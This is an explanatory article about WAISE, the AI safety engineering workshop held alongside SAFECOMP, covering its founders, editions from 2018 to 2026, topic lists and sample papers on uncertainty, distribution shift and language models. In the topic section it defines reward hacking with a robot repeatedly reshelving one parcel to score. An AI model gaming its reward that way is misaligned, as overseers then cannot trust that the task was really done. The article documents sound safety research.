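# WAISE, the AI safety engineering workshop at SAFECOMP: its founding, yearly editions and proceedings

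## What WAISE is and how it began in Västerås in 2018

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a one-day scientific meeting about systems that contain artificial intelligence and could hurt someone if they fail. It takes place each September alongside SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. The first edition met in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018, and SafeComp's *45th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* lists the ninth for Valencia, Spain, in September 2026. Researchers submit papers for peer review, and those whose papers are accepted present and defend them in one room.

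### SAFECOMP and its workshop day

The technical committee on reliability, safety and security (TC7) of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS) founded SAFECOMP in 1979, almost forty years before WAISE began. Despite its name, EWICS is a standing body. Its mission, according to CIPedia's *EWICS*, is to educate, exchange information, and write standards and guidelines for programmable industrial systems. Early conferences met in places as far apart as Stuttgart and Anaheim, California, but SAFECOMP now meets in a different European city each year. SAFECOMP's *About the Conference* lists industries in which a computer fault can kill, including medical devices, avionics, railways, cars and nuclear power plants.

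Sandro Bologna, a co-founder of SAFECOMP, recalled in *CFP* (2016) that the founders wanted industry and universities to meet and talk about real problems. He thought that academics had since taken over the programme committee, while industry's problems grew faster than academic solutions to them. His message, sent to a mailing list for safety engineers, was a reply to Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, who had counted only one person from industry on the committee of a SAFECOMP workshop. Ladkin also remembered a row in 2008, when a committee member suggested that companies sent few papers because they saw SAFECOMP as an academic conference. These are the recollections of two insiders with a grievance, but Ladkin had checked past lists of papers and found that most came from universities and similar laboratories.

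SAFECOMP runs several smaller workshops in parallel the day before the main conference. Erwin Schoitsch, the workshop chair, explained in SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) that at least three independent reviewers read each workshop paper, but that the organisers welcome work in progress and potentially controversial topics. The main conference accepted 20 of 63 submissions that year, and the workshops' looser rules made them an easier way in for a subject without settled methods.

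SAFECOMP's five workshops in 2018 took place on the same day. Three were returning: ASSURE, on the structured arguments engineers use to justify a system's safety; SASSUR, on newer approaches to the same task; and DECSoS, on embedded computers, then in its thirteenth year. WAISE and STRIVE, a workshop on safety, security and privacy in cars, were new. A third new workshop was proposed but did not take place. WAISE already had the most papers of the five, according to *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018), a listing in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography.

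### What safety engineers do, and where learned components cause trouble

Safety engineers identify how a system could cause harm, reduce the risk, and show with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Professional System Safety and Related Societies and Organizations*, a reference appendix for practitioners, describes the discipline as preventing accidents rather than reacting to them, and traces it to missile programmes and the Apollo Moon flights.

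An engineer working on the safety of a car's brakes starts with the hazards. The car might not slow when the driver presses the pedal, or it might brake hard on a motorway when nobody has pressed it. The engineer then works back to possible causes, such as a leaking hydraulic line, a broken sensor wire or an error in the control software, and writes requirements to address each one. These might include a second hydraulic circuit, and a rule that the software must detect a dead sensor within a fixed time and fall back to plain hydraulic braking. Tests then show whether the car meets each requirement. The hazards, causes, requirements and test results all go into a safety case, which Philip Koopman (2025), a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific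 operating environment.

All of this depends on somebody being able to write down what the system should do. With a camera and a neural network that triggers the brakes for pedestrians, no engineer has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Training on a large collection of example pictures has set a great many numbers inside the network, and an engineer cannot read those numbers as a requirement or search them for a forgotten case. A test may show that the network misses a person in a wheelchair at dusk, but not what else it misses.

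In slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy in October 2018, Koopman (2018) listed a validation method for each stage of a self-driving vehicle's software. Traditional software validation covered the interface between the autonomy software and the vehicle. Algorithms that rely on chance or rules of thumb were matched with a "doer/checker" arrangement, in which a simpler component monitors the complex one and intervenes when it leaves a safe range. Koopman put three question marks beside machine learning. The main problem was perception, the stage at which the vehicle works out what is around it.

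The founders of WAISE had framed the problem more broadly that spring. On 26 March, Alexander (2018) sent the *Call for Papers* for the first edition to the same mailing list on which Bologna and Ladkin had exchanged their complaints. Two developments worried the organisers. Intelligent machines were beginning to act in changing and uncertain surroundings while people dropped out of the control loop, and developers were increasingly using machine learning to fit those machines to their surroundings, where they had once used modelling and programming. The resulting statistical models are opaque.

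The organisers saw a particular difficulty in software that is both opaque and acts alone. A person who closely supervises opaque software may catch its mistakes, and an engineer can check written rules before software acts on them unsupervised, but an opaque system that acts alone has neither safeguard. The organisers' examples were autonomous vehicles, robots that care for or assist people, and industrial robots that work beside them. They thought existing safety engineering and law would need revisiting.

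They wrote that work on AI safety ranged from pure moral philosophy to pure engineering, and that safe machines would require both. The list of topics therefore included both safety standards and questions about the values of machines. The call sets out an agenda, but it cites no accident or failed certification and gives no argument that philosophers and engineers would produce safer machines together.

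Authors had eight weeks to submit a position paper of up to five pages, a full paper of up to twelve, or a proposal for a talk. Decisions were scheduled for thirteen days after the deadline. The organisers asked their programme committee to publicise the call, and one member, Faria, forwarded it to the mailing list again in April (Faria, 2018, in *WAISE 2018*).

### The founders and the first steering committee

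Four people organised the first edition. Huascar Espinoza, the contact for the programme committee, worked at CEA LIST, a technology institute of France's atomic energy commission. Orlando Avila-García worked for the Spanish arm of Atos, an information technology company. Andreas Theodorou was at the University of Bath. Rob Alexander lectured at the University of York in high integrity systems engineering, which concerns systems whose failure would be very costly or dangerous.

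They recruited a steering committee of six, and here the balance tipped towards AI:

- Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI
- Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre based at Berkeley
- Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI
- Raja Chatila, of the robotics institute ISIR at Sorbonne University
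- Nozha Boujemaa, of the French computing institute INRIA and the DATAIA Institute
- Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University

Koopman was the only one of the six whose main field was safety engineering, and he also sat on SAFECOMP's programme committee that year. The list of names therefore included people from both communities, with Alexander and Koopman as the clearest links to the safety side. It is harder to tell how much the steering committee did. Koopman gave the keynote and Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper, but the other four do not appear in the day's programme.

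### The programme of 18 September 2018

WAISE had Room 109 of the Aros Congress Center from 8:30 am to 6 pm, a longer day than any other workshop had planned. Koopman opened it with an hour-long talk on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicle safety. The programme has no abstract of the talk, and the NASA slides from three weeks later are the closest guide to its technical part. The next morning, Koopman spoke at the main conference, comparing the car industry's safety practices with accepted principles.

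After lunch, François Terrier had a half-hour slot on the challenges of qualifying safety-critical components based on machine learning. Qualifying a component means showing, usually to a regulator's or customer's satisfaction, that it is fit for its intended role. At this point, an unreadable neural network becomes a commercial problem as well as a scientific one. Terrier came from the same French commission as Espinoza and returned to the subject at a later workshop, SafeAI, with a talk on "evolutionary" qualification.

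Around the two talks the organisers arranged seventeen papers in six sessions.

| Time | Session | Papers | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30–10:30 | Machine Learning Safety and Reliability | 3 | Jin Zhang, Rob Ashmore |
| 11:00–12:20 | Uncertainty in Automated Driving | 4 | Hari Balaji |
| 13:50–14:50 | Challenges in AI Safety | 3 | Huascar Espinoza |
| 14:50–15:30 | Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems | 2 | Orlando Avila-García |
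| 16:00–17:00 | Human-Inspired Approaches to AI Safety | 3 | Ilse Verdiesen |
| 17:00–17:40 | Runtime Risk Assessment in Automated Driving | 2 | Timo Latvala |

Two of the six sessions had automated driving in their titles, and cars came up in others too. The day's programme also covered moral responsibility, autonomous weapons and the neuropsychology of human values, which are far from SAFECOMP's usual subjects.

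Each session ended in a debate panel with at least one named discussant. The 2018 programme does not explain this format, but Espinoza used it again at SafeAI, a sister workshop. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) describe three roles in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*. A chair moderates and keeps time. Presenters give a ten-minute talk and then join the debate. Discussants read the session's papers beforehand, give a critical review of them and take part in the general discussion. The organisers of AISafety (2019), a related workshop that Espinoza helped to run, said they used short pitches and a shared panel because people need debate to stay engaged through a long day.

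The Västerås timetable fits that pattern. Every session allowed twenty minutes per paper, including the panel, so if presenters kept to ten minutes, about half the time was left for discussion. There is no record of whether they did. The discussants all had other roles in the workshop. Espinoza and Avila-García were organisers, Latvala chaired another session, and Zhang, Ashmore and Verdiesen had papers in the programme. Ashmore's paper was in the session that Ashmore was to discuss, which is perhaps why that session had a second discussant.

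The day ended with a best paper award, but no public record seems to name the winner. The main conference gave a separate prize, SAFECOMP's *Best Paper Award* (2018), to Christoph Schorn, Andre Guntoro and Gerd Ascheid for a method of catching errors in the chips that run deep neural networks. It came with 1,000 euros from the publisher Springer.

### Why SAFECOMP?

The founders appear to have left no account of why they took their workshop to SAFECOMP, and the call for papers does not explain the choice. They may have chosen it because Koopman already sat on the conference's programme committee and because SAFECOMP had begun to cover AI safety. The main conference included the prize-winning paper on neural-network chips and another on validating a machine-learning function in automated driving. At the neighbouring ASSURE workshop, two researchers spoke about how to argue that systems that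 learn are safe.

The closest thing to a founder's rationale for WAISE came two years later, in *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides for a project to map the field. The slides describe AI safety as a newly recognised domain that is "stretching the limits" of traditional safety engineering. On that view, AI safety grows out of the older discipline, which makes a conference of safety engineers a natural place to begin. However, the slides do not mention WAISE, and they may reflect Espinoza's views in 2020 more than those of the four organisers in 2018.

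Espinoza also took AI safety to a second audience, AI researchers. Four months after Västerås, on 27 January 2019, the first SafeAI workshop met in Honolulu as part of the annual conference of AAAI, one of the main scientific societies for AI. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues edited its papers as *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) co-organised the workshop. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) repeats the aims in the WAISE call almost word for word, covering AI safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards. CSER's stated purpose was to embed safety in the wider field of AI, whereas WAISE had taken much the same agenda to the people who certify brakes and railway signals. By 2021 five of the six members of WAISE's first steering committee, all but Boujemaa,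 were also reviewing papers for SafeAI.

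## The editions from 2019 to 2026: host cities, online years and keynotes

Espinoza brought the agenda to AI researchers through SafeAI, but WAISE stayed with SAFECOMP. It has been held every September since Västerås, twice entirely online. The dates and cities are easy to establish, but the keynotes are harder because from 2020 SAFECOMP generally left the workshops to publish their own timetables on separate pages, and its general programmes list no WAISE speaker after 2019. The table marks these gaps as "Not established", though there may well have been a keynote in those years.

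| Edition | Date | City | Mode | Keynote speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 September 2018 | Västerås | In person | Philip Koopman |
| 2nd | 10 September 2019 | Turku | In person | Mario Trapp; Zakaria Chihani (no title given) |
| 3rd | 15 September 2020 | Lisbon (planned) | Online | Not established |
| 4th | 7 September 2021 | York (in name) | Online | Not established |
| 5th | 6 September 2022 | Munich | Hybrid | Not established |
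| 6th | 19 September 2023 | Toulouse | In person | Not established |
| 7th | 17 September 2024 | Florence | In person | Not established |
| 8th | 9 September 2025 | Stockholm | In person | Not established |
| 9th | 22 September 2026 | Valencia | In person | Not established |

From 2023 onwards, "in person" rests on the venues that the organisers published. Some speakers may still have joined remotely.

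### Turku, 2019

SAFECOMP's theme for 2019, the safety and security of autonomous systems, was close to WAISE's own subject. The chairs wrote in SafeComp's *Conference Programme* (2019) that safety-critical systems were starting to rely on technologies new to them, including AI. Koopman moderated the main conference's industrial panel, with members from BMW, Intel, Space Systems Finland and a French transport research institute. The same five workshops as in Västerås met on the opening day.

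Mario Trapp, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, gave the first WAISE keynote, an hour-long talk on the safety assurance of autonomous systems and "bridging the gap between research and industry". The programme prints abstracts for the main conference's three keynotes but not for this one, so the title is the only indication of what Trapp argued. The gap was a source of frustration at SAFECOMP, as Bologna's complaint three years earlier had shown.

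The programme lists another hour-long "keynote talk session" after lunch, with the name Zakaria Chihani but no title. Chihani worked at CEA LIST, as Espinoza did, and was one of that year's organisers. Chihani seems to have given the talk. However, the morning keynote's heading includes the name of its chair, Simos Gerasimou, who was also an organiser, so Chihani may have been chairing the session for an unnamed speaker.

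The workshop had ten papers in four sessions, on standards and certification, assuring AI-based systems, uncertainty, and autonomous systems, down from seventeen papers in six sessions the year before. The time for papers fell from five hours and forty minutes to three and a half hours. The organisers kept the debate panel at the end of each session, though the programme no longer lists discussants. They also added three posters. The presenters shared ten minutes to introduce their work, and participants could then talk to them during the coffee breaks and lunch.

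The last session before the best paper award was titled "Towards a Body of Knowledge for Assured Robotics and Autonomous Systems". A body of knowledge is an organised account of what people in a profession need to know, often used as the basis for training and qualifications. In 2019, engineers had little of this kind for learned components. The session lasted fifty minutes, longer than any two papers together. The programme lists neither a speaker for the session nor the winner of the award, and it does not specify who would write or maintain the body of knowledge.

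### A change of organisers

Andreas Theodorou, who had moved from Bath to Umeå University in Sweden, was the only one of the four founding organisers to stay on for the workshop's second year. Three new organisers joined him: Chihani, Gerasimou of the University of York, and Guillaume Charpiat of INRIA (WAISE, 2019).

Alexander and Espinoza moved up to the steering committee, and Virginia Dignum, also of Umeå, joined them. The three replaced Nitzberg, Yampolskiy and Boujemaa, while Russell, Chatila and Koopman stayed, so the committee still had six members. Because it had lost Yampolskiy and gained Alexander, a safety engineer, it leaned less towards AI than the first committee.

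The organising team changed again in 2020. Chihani and Gerasimou stayed, and Orlando Avila-García of Atos returned after a year away. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin and Chih-Hong Cheng of the car-parts maker DENSO also joined. Three of the five organisers now worked for companies, up from none in 2019.

Companies also had a fair share of the reviewing. The notice for the third edition (WAISE, 2020) lists thirty-four programme committee members, about ten of whom worked for companies, including Bosch, BMW, Nvidia and the self-driving firm Argo AI. Ladkin had once counted only one person from industry on the committee of another SAFECOMP workshop. WAISE did better by that measure, although company engineers who review papers do not necessarily bring their company's own problems to the meeting. The same notice lists Boujemaa back on the steering committee, which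 then had seven members.

The calls for 2022 and 2024 list the same five organisers as in 2020. The membership of the committees for 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026 has not been established, nor has that of any steering committee after 2020. The same five probably ran WAISE for at least five years, since the team is unlikely to have broken up in 2021 or 2023 and then reassembled. Cheng moved from DENSO to Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, and then to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Avila-García moved from Atos to the Arquimea Research Center in Spain.

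### The online years, 2020 and 2021

The third edition was planned for the VIP Executive Art's Hotel in Lisbon, and the call from WAISE (2020) still gives that address. The conference and its workshops then moved online. The organisers announced later submission deadlines in SafeComp's *Workshops* (2020) and said that Springer would publish the papers as planned.

SAFECOMP used Zoom for the presentations and Mattermost, a chat service, for discussion. SafeComp's *Program* (2020) describes a separate Mattermost channel for each paper. This format lets people write questions at any hour and gives authors time to think before answering, but it is poorly suited to a live panel debate on a whole group of papers. It is unknown whether the panels continued in some form over Zoom. The conference's workshop page links to final programmes for two of the four workshops, but for WAISE it gives only a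 call for papers and the address of the workshop's own site.

That year's main conference had two sessions on the assurance of learning-enabled systems, with six papers in total. Koopman chaired one session, and Cheng had a paper in it on making neural networks for 3D object detection safer. Researchers involved in WAISE could now present this work at the main conference, and the workshop was no longer the obvious place for all of it.

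The 2021 workshops were planned for York but took place online. The preface to *Computer safety, reliability, and security* (Habli, Sujan and colleagues, 2021), the volume of that year's workshop papers, attributes the change to "uncertainties around COVID-19 restrictions". Gerasimou, who worked in York, was one of the volume's five editors. The explanation covers only the workshops, so it does not establish whether the main conference also met online or brought some people to York. The 2021 WAISE programme and any keynote are also unconfirmed.

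Bibliographies wrongly suggest that WAISE met in person in 2020 and 2021. The title of the 2020 workshop volume includes "Lisbon, Portugal, September 15, 2020", and the title of the 2021 volume names York. Library catalogues copy these titles. Someone counting host cities from the titles would get nine, but WAISE has met in only seven.

### Munich, Toulouse and Florence

The fifth edition was held both in Munich and by video link. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) announced a hybrid event at which authors could present remotely. SafeComp's *Program* (2022) lists six workshops, scheduled from nine to five, and marks two as online only, neither of them WAISE. ERCIM News (2022), which had expected eight workshops, reported that the DECSoS workshop on embedded computers also planned a hybrid day.

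The 2022 call also invited doctoral students to submit sole-authored papers of up to six pages on their dissertation research. The 2019 and 2020 calls had no such category. It let students show unfinished projects to reviewers in the field, some of whom also hired in it.

Two of the three keynotes at the main conference in Munich were about AI. Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull spoke on complexity, intelligence, autonomy and openness as four sources of untrustworthy AI, and Corina Apachiţe of the car-parts maker Continental asked how to argue for safety when AI drives mobility. These were SAFECOMP keynotes, given on the days after the workshops, and could easily be mistaken for the missing WAISE keynotes.

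In 2023 the workshops met at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, while the main conference used a hotel in the city. SafeComp's *Program* (2023) schedules the workshops until 6:30 p.m., an hour and a half later than in Munich. SafeComp (2023) lists the sixth edition of WAISE among seven workshops, with an eighth cancelled, but gives no speaker or timetable for WAISE.

WAISE met at the NH Hotel in Florence on 17 September 2024. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024) no longer offers remote presentation, which suggests that the organisers expected authors to travel. Four workshops took place that day, half as many as in Stockholm a year later. SafeComp's *Workshops Program* (2024) lists five and a half hours of WAISE sessions between nine and five, starting with an hour before the first coffee break. Trapp's keynote had filled that hour in Turku, but the Florence timetable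 does not show how WAISE used it.

### Stockholm and Valencia

The Stockholm organisers reported a record eight workshops in their post-conference slides, SafeComp's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025). All eight were held on 9 September. One was the Scandinavian Conference on System and Software Safety, a separate annual meeting that joined SAFECOMP for the year. The publisher's description of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (2025) confirms that WAISE was in its eighth edition.

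The slides list 198 participants for the conference and workshops together and 140 for the conference, so nearly sixty people may have come only for the workshops. Equal numbers came from universities and industry. That is a better balance than Ladkin found in the lists of papers, but attending a conference is easier than getting a company's permission to publish. The slides give no attendance figure for WAISE.

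They do name the two keynote speakers of another workshop, SafetyNXT, which was new that year and deals with disruptive challenges to safety. One was Koopman, who had opened the first WAISE seven years earlier. AI was also a major topic at the main conference. Sebastian Hallensleben gave a keynote on European AI standards, and Mary Cummings gave one on what California's data on self-driving cars show about the shortcomings of academic research. A panel then debated how to build AI systems that comply with the law.

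The ninth WAISE was scheduled for 22 September 2026 in the Nexus building of the Universitat Politècnica de València. SafeComp's *Program at-a-Glance* (2026) gives all the workshops the same timetable, with five slots between 9:00 and 18:00 and seven hours of sessions in total. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) refers readers to the workshop's own page for the papers and speakers at WAISE.

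### The newer AI workshops

SAFECOMP held seven other workshops alongside WAISE in Valencia, and several of them covered topics that WAISE had once been largely alone in covering. Only WAISE and DECSoS have been on SAFECOMP's list of workshops every year since 2018. STRIVE, the workshop on cars that started on the same day as WAISE, was last listed in 2019. USDAI, on the foundations of safe distributed AI, joined the list in 2020 and was the first of the other workshops to have AI in its name. It met online for its first three editions and was no longer listed by 2023.

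The 2026 list includes three first editions (SafeComp, 2026). One, CSRIS, was about secure supply chains for industry, and the other two were about AI.

ORCAS was about over-reliance on "cognitive AI systems" in safety-critical fields. People over-rely on a system when they trust it more than its performance justifies, as when an operator stops checking a diagnosis because the last hundred were right. Over-reliance weakens close human supervision, which was a safeguard against opaque software in WAISE's founding argument. If supervisors trust the software too much, they stop catching its mistakes, and having a human in charge can add little safety.

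DAIES covered dependable AI in embedded systems, the computers inside vehicles, satellites, medical devices and factory machines. These computers have little memory and power, and they must often respond within a fixed time. Joaquín Gracia-Morán of the host university and Sergio Cuenca-Asensi of the University of Alicante organised the workshop as part of an EU-funded project on AI chips for spacecraft.

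SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* (2026) lists nine papers and a keynote by Daniel Gutiérrez, founder of the chip-design company Intigia. According to the keynote abstract, ordinary deep learning has unpredictable response times, uses a lot of power, and is hard to certify under the standards for aircraft and space electronics. Gutiérrez proposes designing hardware and software together and using neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate how nerve cells signal to each other. The abstract gives no measurements, and Intigia develops this kind of hardware. The case looks stronger for power than for certification, because a more efficient chip saves energy whatever network it runs but does not make the network easier for an engineer to understand.

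Some of the DAIES papers would have been unusual at WAISE. One team fired protons at a small AI computer to see how radiation interrupts it, and another tested smart sensors for errors caused by radiation. Even a well-trained network may fail in these cases because a particle has disturbed the chip. Other papers were much closer to WAISE's usual topics, including one on a safety monitor for mission-critical AI and one that assessed language models in cars. Majed Mohammed's paper had "AI Safety Engineering" in its title.

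SafeComp's *1st International Workshop on Assuring AI-Enabled Distributed Systems in Safety-Critical Domains* (2026) announced another new AI workshop for Valencia, on much the same subject as USDAI. That workshop could have further increased the competition for authors, but it does not appear in the final list of eight. All the workshops ran in parallel, so anyone who wanted to hear both the WAISE and the DAIES papers had to move between rooms.

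## What the workshop means by AI safety engineering, and how that has changed

WAISE's organisers did not define "AI safety engineering" in their calls for papers of 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 or 2024. In all five, they gave the same broad purpose, which covers the safety engineering of systems that contain AI, their ethical design, and the rules and standards that apply to them. The more specific topics listed under that purpose changed over time.

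"AI safety engineering" usually means ensuring that a system containing AI is safe, but it can also mean using AI to do a safety engineer's work. The organisers invited papers on both from the start, as every list of topics includes "AI applied to safety engineering". The use of AI for safety engineering became more prominent once language models arrived.

### The topic lists from 2018 to 2024

The copy of the 2018 call that Faria forwarded had 29 topics. Many, such as risk assessment, runtime monitoring and certification, were ordinary safety engineering applied to a new kind of component. Others came from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The table shows the main topics that were added, dropped or kept.

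| Topic | Meaning | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 and 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Giving a machine values compatible with human ones | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goal alignment | Making a machine pursue the goal its designers had in mind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loss of values and catastrophic forgetting | A system loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new | Yes | No | No | No |
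| Weaponization | Turning AI systems into weapons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zero-sum and trolley problems | Choices in which one side's gain is another's loss, or every option harms someone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising a system that does more than people can check | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Negative side effects | Damage a system does while pursuing its goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
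| Reward hacking | Scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Live data differ from the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-autonomy teaming | People and autonomous machines share a task | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Formal methods | Proving mathematically that a system has a given property | No | No | No | Yes |
| Generative AI and language models | Using them to engineer safety-critical systems | No | No | No | Yes |

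A warehouse robot can illustrate two of these terms. Suppose its developers reward it for every parcel it puts on a shelf. If it learns to take the same parcel off the shelf and put it back all day, it is reward hacking. If it shelves the parcels properly but knocks over a ladder on the way, because nobody penalised that during training, the fallen ladder is a negative side effect.

WAISE's organisers made their largest cut to the topic list in 2019, when they removed six topics and added one, the safety of a learning system that must choose between trying new actions and repeating ones that work. They also moved standards and certification from twenty-fifth place to first. The reordering may have been just tidying, since the new list includes algorithmic bias twice. Three of the four organisers were new that year, which might explain the changes, but Stuart Russell, who is well known for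 his work on value alignment, was still on the steering committee when they removed that topic.

In 2020 the organisers cut most of the introduction to WAISE's call, including the argument that safe machines need both philosophy and engineering and the warning about opaque systems that act alone. They also added human-autonomy teaming to its topics. The founders had worried about people dropping out of the control loop, whereas researchers who study teaming assume that people will stay in it and look at how to divide the work between them and the machines. The 2022 call lists the same 25 topics.

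The next known changes, in WAISE's 2024 call, restored one alignment topic and removed another. The organisers brought back scalable oversight under its original heading, "human-in-the-loop", and dropped negative side effects. They also added formal methods and language models, bringing the list to 26 topics. The list has always included ethical design, machine-readable ethical rules and "bounded morality", a phrase the organisers do not explain in any of the calls.

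The comparison cannot cover 2025 or 2026, because no public copy of the 2025 call was found and SafeComp's 2026 workshop page names WAISE but lists no topics for it.

### From training data to artificial general intelligence

The papers at the first edition had an even wider range than the topics suggest. "Boxing Clever", by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill, was near the practical end and covered techniques for understanding training data and monitoring distributional shift. These techniques matter because test results are weaker evidence of how a neural network will perform on data unlike the test data. A network trained on summer roads may perform well in every test and then fail in snow, without any fault in the software or the computer.

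In a basic form of shift monitoring, an engineer records the range of each measurement in the training data and sets an alarm to go off when a live value falls outside it. For example, each training picture for a car's camera might have an average brightness between 40 and 200 on a scale of 0 to 255. A live picture at 15 would trigger the alarm, and the car could slow down or hand over to a simpler system. This check takes little computation and is easy to explain to a regulator, but it misses unfamiliar combinations. If the training data include dark pictures and pictures taken at high speed, but no dark pictures taken at high speed, a live picture with that combination passes both range checks.

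"A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI", by Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Roman Yampolskiy, was at the other end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. The paper applies ideas from psychopathology, the study of mental disorders, to harmful behaviour in machines. This may help researchers describe behaviour that isn't caused by a single broken part. It is harder to see how the approach could support a safety case, which concerns a specific application in a specific operating environment. In 2018 nobody could specify either for an AGI, and there were no AGIs in which to study disorders.

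The same researchers also worked on much narrower problems. Behzadan and Munir had another paper that day on protecting deep Q-networks from attackers who try to manipulate their behaviour. A deep Q-network is a type of neural network that learns which actions earn the most reward. Behzadan returned in 2019 with a method of benchmarking how well such systems withstand attack. Some researchers on SAFECOMP's 2018 programme therefore worked on both alignment and engineering.

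Two other papers from 2018 dealt directly with how the fields relate. John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli asked what is "acceptably safe" for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Safety cases use that phrase, and reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning. Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight co-authors wrote about how the "mindsets" of AI and system safety differ, and how the differences affect the safety of autonomous vehicles.

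Alignment researchers want to know whether a system is pursuing the right goal, while safety engineers want to know whether the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. A car with the right goal may still hit a pedestrian its camera missed, and one with a slightly wrong goal may be acceptably safe if a separate device limits its speed and keeps it away from people. Reward hacking belongs to both fields, because an engineer can treat it as a cause of a hazard and write a requirement against it. Value alignment is much harder to turn into a testable requirement. This may be why the workshop kept reward hacking as a topic in 2019 and dropped value alignment, but the organisers gave no reason.

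### Measuring uncertainty, 2018 to 2019

Uncertainty takes up only one line of every topic list, but four of the seventeen papers in 2018 were about it, and in 2019 it had its own session, with three of the ten papers. Michael Kläs worked on uncertainty in both years.

In 2018 Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer presented a "practice-driven classification" of uncertainty in machine-learning applications. Such a classification is useful to engineers because different sources of uncertainty need different remedies. A network may misread a traffic sign because it was poorly trained, because there is mud on the lens, or because the car has entered a country whose signs were missing from the training data. More training may fix the first problem, but the second requires cleaning the lens, and the third requires a rule about where the car may drive.

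A year later Kläs and Lena Sembach presented "uncertainty wrappers", software placed around an existing model that adds an uncertainty estimate to each of the model's outputs. The estimates are meant to be "situation-aware", that is, to depend on the conditions in which the model is working.

An example with invented figures shows why the conditions matter. Engineers test a sign-reading network on 10,000 pictures, 9,000 taken in dry weather and 1,000 in rain. The network misreads 90 of the dry-weather pictures and 110 of those taken in rain.

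| Conditions | Pictures | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The overall error rate of 2% underestimates the chance of an error in rain by a factor of more than five. If the engineers allow the car to act on a sign only when the chance of error is below 5%, a car that uses the overall rate will act on every reading, even in rain. A car that uses separate rates for dry weather and rain will act on the network's readings when it is dry, and slow down or look for other evidence when it rains.

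The estimate must also allow for the size of the test. A network that makes errors on 11% of 1,000 pictures could have a somewhat higher true error rate. A standard approximation gives an upper limit of about 12.6% at 95% confidence. With only 100 rainy pictures and 11 errors, the limit rises to about 16%. A cautious engineer uses the upper limit, so the car drives more carefully when there is less evidence.

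The method does not help in snow if the tests included no snow, because the engineers then have no error rate to use. They need a distributional shift monitor to detect when this happens. The method also depends on the rain in the tests being like the rain on the road. It makes a network's errors more predictable, which is useful in a safety case, but it does not make the network readable.

Also at Turku, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who had written about uncertainty in automated driving the year before, proposed using partial specifications to work around the missing specification. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, but an engineer can write some true statements that software can check, for example that a pedestrian does not vanish between one video frame and the next.

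John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani presented a method for the formal verification of tree ensembles. These models combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the input, and they are easier to check mathematically than large neural networks. The paper is in SafeComp's 2019 programme, although the 2019, 2020 and 2022 calls do not list formal methods as a topic.

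### Language models as tools and as hazards

The organisers' 2024 invitation concerned the use of generative AI "in engineering safety-critical systems". Used this way, a language model helps engineers do their work and need not be part of the finished car or aircraft. Two of the nine WAISE papers listed in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* fit this description.

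One is about using generative AI to help with fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a car with two hydraulic brake circuits, the event "no brakes" might require both circuits to fail. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing over a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million.

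The calculated risk is too low if the tree leaves out a cause. Suppose both circuits draw on the same fluid reservoir, which fails with a probability of one in ten thousand. The true risk is then about a hundred times the calculated one. An assistant that drafts a tidy tree without the reservoir could do more harm than one that makes obvious mistakes, because the engineer has less reason to check the tree. But it would be valuable if it suggested the reservoir to an engineer who had forgotten it. Anyone testing such a tool therefore needs to count the causes it misses as well as the time it saves.

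The other paper combines generative AI with digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular machines, to find unsafe interactions between a vehicle's features. Two features may each be safe alone but dangerous together, as when one speeds the car up to keep pace with traffic while another acts to slow it for a bend. A language model's errors are less of a problem here because engineers can run each suggested conflict in the simulation and discard the false ones, though they still cannot see the conflicts the model missed.

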